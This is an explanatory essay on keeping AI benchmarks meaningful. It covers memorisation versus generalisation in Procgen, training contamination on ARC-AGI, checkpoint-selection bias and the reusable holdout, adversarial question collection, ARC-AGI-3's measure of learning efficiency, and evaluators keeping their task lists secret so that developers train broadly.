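If a general method for working out the answers takes as much capacity as memorising the answers for 500 houses, memorising takes less capacity for 100 houses and much more for 10,000. Memorising also becomes harder to learn as variety increases, because the agent gets less practice on each level. With 200 million steps of training, it spends an average of 2 million steps on each of 100 levels but only 2,000 on each of 100,000. These are reasons to expect variety to help, but it may not, because training doesn't always find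 the solution that takes the least capacity.

The argument also doesn't cover shortcuts that work across houses. A generator can change the floor plan in every house and still put the key in the study 70% of the time. The rule "always answer 'the study'" is easier to learn than either a list or a map, and training on more houses from the same generator won't make the agent less likely to learn it.

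A second experiment shows how misleading a score can be without variety. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, so that an agent always began on the first level and had to complete each one to reach the next. Agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but putting the levels in random order revealed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

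Procgen's agents were small networks trained from scratch. Language models trained on puzzles are a more recent example, and they illustrate a drawback of generating environments. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks based on a 2019 proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet. In its first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private.

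According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), keeping the test puzzles private no longer protects the test. A developer can have a model write and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with software, and train on the correct reasoning. By repeating this for millions of puzzles, the developer can give the model practice on many that resemble the private ones. The foundation, which runs the benchmarks, believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much that training contributed to its score.

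Such training prepares an agent for new puzzles of the same kind, much as training on 10,000 levels prepared agents for new Procgen levels. Training on many houses from one generator suits a developer who only needs an agent for those houses, but it makes them a poorer test of how the agent copes with an unfamiliar kind of building. The foundation concludes that private test sets now have to differ in kind from anything public.

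### Limiting how often anyone looks

Developers can wear out a held-out set without training on it, just by using it to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on the same 100 questions, and every one of them has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to score about 78.6%, which is 8.6 points too high. On 100 fresh questions, it would average 70% again.

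The bias depends more on the number of questions than on the number of checkpoints. Testing 1,000 checkpoints instead of 20 would raise it only from 8.6 points to about 15, while using 1,000 questions instead of 100 would cut it to 2.7. Checkpoints from a single training run tend to miss the same questions, which reduces the bias. If the errors in their scores had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would be half as large.

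The usual remedy is a third set of questions. The developer trains on one set, chooses a checkpoint with another and reports the score on a final set that nobody has consulted. Competitions do something similar. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to that year's two ARC competitions. With so many entries, a few would top a noisy leaderboard partly by luck. The competitions had public and private leaderboards, and the organisers awarded the ARC-AGI-2 prizes based on the private one.

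The final set lasts only as long as people refrain from acting on its results. If a team sees a disappointing score, changes the agent and tests it again, the final set has become another set for choosing. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to slow this down in *The reusable holdout*. The developer never sees the held-out questions or the agent's answers to them. Software compares the agent's score on an ordinary working set with its score on the held-out set, and reports

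- the working score, if the two are within a set threshold of each other
- the held-out score plus a little random noise, if they aren't

The software also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't work out its exact value. Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If an agent scores 78% on the working set and 76% on the held-out set, the software reports 78%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If another agent scores 85% and 74%, the software reports something like 74.6%, which warns the developer that the 85% was partly luck or memorisation. The software can give only a fixed number of these warnings, and the held-out set is retired when they run out.

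Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of safe comparisons can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of them trigger a warning. In a simulation with random labels, no classifier could beat 50% accuracy, but repeated use of an ordinary held-out set made one appear to do well. The reusable version kept its estimates near 50%.

When the reusable holdout is used with agents trained on questions, the working set should consist of questions the agent has not practised, which the developer can use freely to compare versions. If the agent has practised them, its score there may be close to 100%, so almost every comparison will trigger a warning and the budget will soon run out. The method also protects only a particular set of questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a related technique for leaderboards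 guards against fitting a fixed data set too closely, but a developer can still learn what sort of task an evaluator uses and specialise in that.

### Writing questions that the current agent gets wrong

Researchers can keep writing new questions aimed at the current model's weaknesses instead of protecting old ones. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) did this for the task of judging whether a statement follows from a passage. People tried to write statements that a model would misjudge, and other people checked that the intended answers were right. The researchers trained a stronger model with the new examples and repeated the process for a total of three rounds. Training on the collected examples improved models' results on several existing tests, while the new test questions remained difficult. Dynabench (2021) is a public platform for collecting examples in this way.

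Later experiments gave mixed results on how well the training carries over. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found that models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of adversarial data collection. On a test written by experts, their models made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. The two studies used different tasks, but the number of rounds may also matter, because a few rounds may mostly teach a model to avoid the mistakes peculiar to one earlier model.

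For an agent in simulated houses, software could generate thousands of houses and keep those where the agent fails. The developer would then have to account for chance when measuring improvement. Suppose an agent chooses its answers partly at random and has a 10% chance of missing each question. If the developer asks the missed questions again without training the agent, it will get about 90% of them right. The gain from training is therefore the trained agent's score minus the score of an untrained copy that answers the same questions again.

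Comparisons between agents on questions collected this way are also unfair. The questions are hard for the agent used to find them, but may be easy for another agent with different weaknesses. Because the questions change from round to round, a score of 60% may also reflect very different abilities this year and last year. A developer who wants to track progress still needs a fixed, secret set of ordinary questions alongside them.

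### Measuring how quickly an agent learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that most AI tests are flawed because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. A high score then shows how much practice the system had, not necessarily how good it is at learning. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. Suppose two agents both answer 90% of questions about a new house correctly, one after walking 50 steps and the other after 5,000. On this view, the first agent did better, even though their scores are the same.

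ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, applies the idea to agents. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with at least six levels. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who were also new to the game, and thinking between actions doesn't count towards the total.

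The score means little unless the games are new, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way to check this. The developers ask whether one program could solve two of the games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar. Two houses from one generator would fail this check because the same program for exploring and mapping would work in both.

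Frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. In ARC Prize's analysis of their failures, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. But ARC Prize tests models in two setups, and scores differ greatly between them. The table gives scores as percentages. Those for GPT-6 Astra are its best across several levels of reasoning effort and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those for the other two models come from Faisal.

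| | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

In the standard setup, every model uses the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the memory features each model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets long. The standard setup allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, while the adapted one is closer to how a company would run its own model, so ARC Prize reports the two results separately.

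The two setups differ in how much the agent retains of what it has just seen and worked out. The same model plays in both, so anything it had memorised in training would be available in both, and the gap of 30 or more points is not a sign that the models had memorised the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. No frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level of that game after the first. Reasoning effort also mattered much less in the adapted setup. At the "low" setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

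The models do seem to build something like a world model of each game. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. In a third setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that checked its predictions against what it then observed. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. (The median covers only people who completed the level.)

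This is strong evidence that the agent can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. It is weaker evidence about learning efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only actions taken during the game. A model trained on a million similar games would look as efficient as one trained on none if both took the same number of actions. The novelty check compares the test games with each other and with existing video games, but it can't cover games that a developer later generates privately.

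Help from outside the game can raise a score in the same way. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an experiment on the 25 published games in which one agent learned from manuals written by another. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 with GPT-5.6's manuals, slightly above the human baseline of 95.4. Its score didn't count the actions GPT-5.6 had taken to discover the rules. The result shows that a model can use a good description of a world, but not that it could have produced one.

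If an agent learns only by taking notes, a developer can delete the notes and test it on the same game again as if for the first time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files while it plays, without changing the model's parameters on the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The developer will still have seen the score, however, and may use it to choose the next version.

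### Making broad improvement worthwhile

Even when the questions are secret, a developer who knows which skills a benchmark covers has a reason to train those skills and neglect the rest. Giving every model the same practice makes drilling for a test less worthwhile, but it doesn't reward skills that the test leaves out. Truong and colleagues ask how an evaluator could reward those skills, including ones it has no test for.

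Suppose four skills matter equally for an agent in a house: finding objects, knowing which rooms connect, understanding locks and planning short routes. The evaluator has tests only for the first two. If the evaluator publishes that list, the developer does best by spending its whole budget on those two. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection that omits some tasks can guarantee the best overall outcome, because a different model might have done much better on the omitted tasks.

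Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tests secret and announces only that it will pick one at random. A developer who thinks any of the four skills might come up will train all four. The agent will then understand locks even though the evaluator has no test for them. This works because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test.

How well it works depends on the developer's beliefs. If the developer's expected mix of tasks is π and the mix that matters to society is μ, the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

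4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two mixes. If the developer expects the four skills with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% instead of 25% each, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. With scores from 0 to 100, this limit could be as high as 40 points, so the guarantee is loose. Once TV reaches 0.25, the guarantee adds no information, because the loss can never exceed B.

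Repeated testing gradually gives the list away. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round, out of |F| possible tasks, and the developer starts with the right beliefs, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

With 400 possible tasks, the limit after ten rounds is about 0.1B if each round uses one task and 0.67B if each uses eight. But a score based on a single task is very noisy. Using eight tasks cuts the variance to about an eighth, so an evaluator who wants a stable leaderboard has to reveal more.

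The remedy is to keep adding tasks the test has missed, for example from reports of agents failing in use. Truong and colleagues simulated this with data from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, which they reduced to eight underlying skills. The simulated evaluator initially knew of tasks for only four of these skills. The simulated developer's training kept drifting further from what mattered unless the evaluator updated the tasks, in which case the drift grew at first and then shrank. Faster updates allowed the evaluator to reveal more tasks at a time. Revealing many tasks and updating them slowly, as many benchmarks do, worked worst.

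This suggests a way to use one growing set of questions for both training and testing. An evaluator could test agents on secret questions, release those questions for training after each round, and draw the next round from a pool that includes new skills. Nobody has yet shown that real developers would respond as the simulated one did. New tests may also arrive too slowly. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key.
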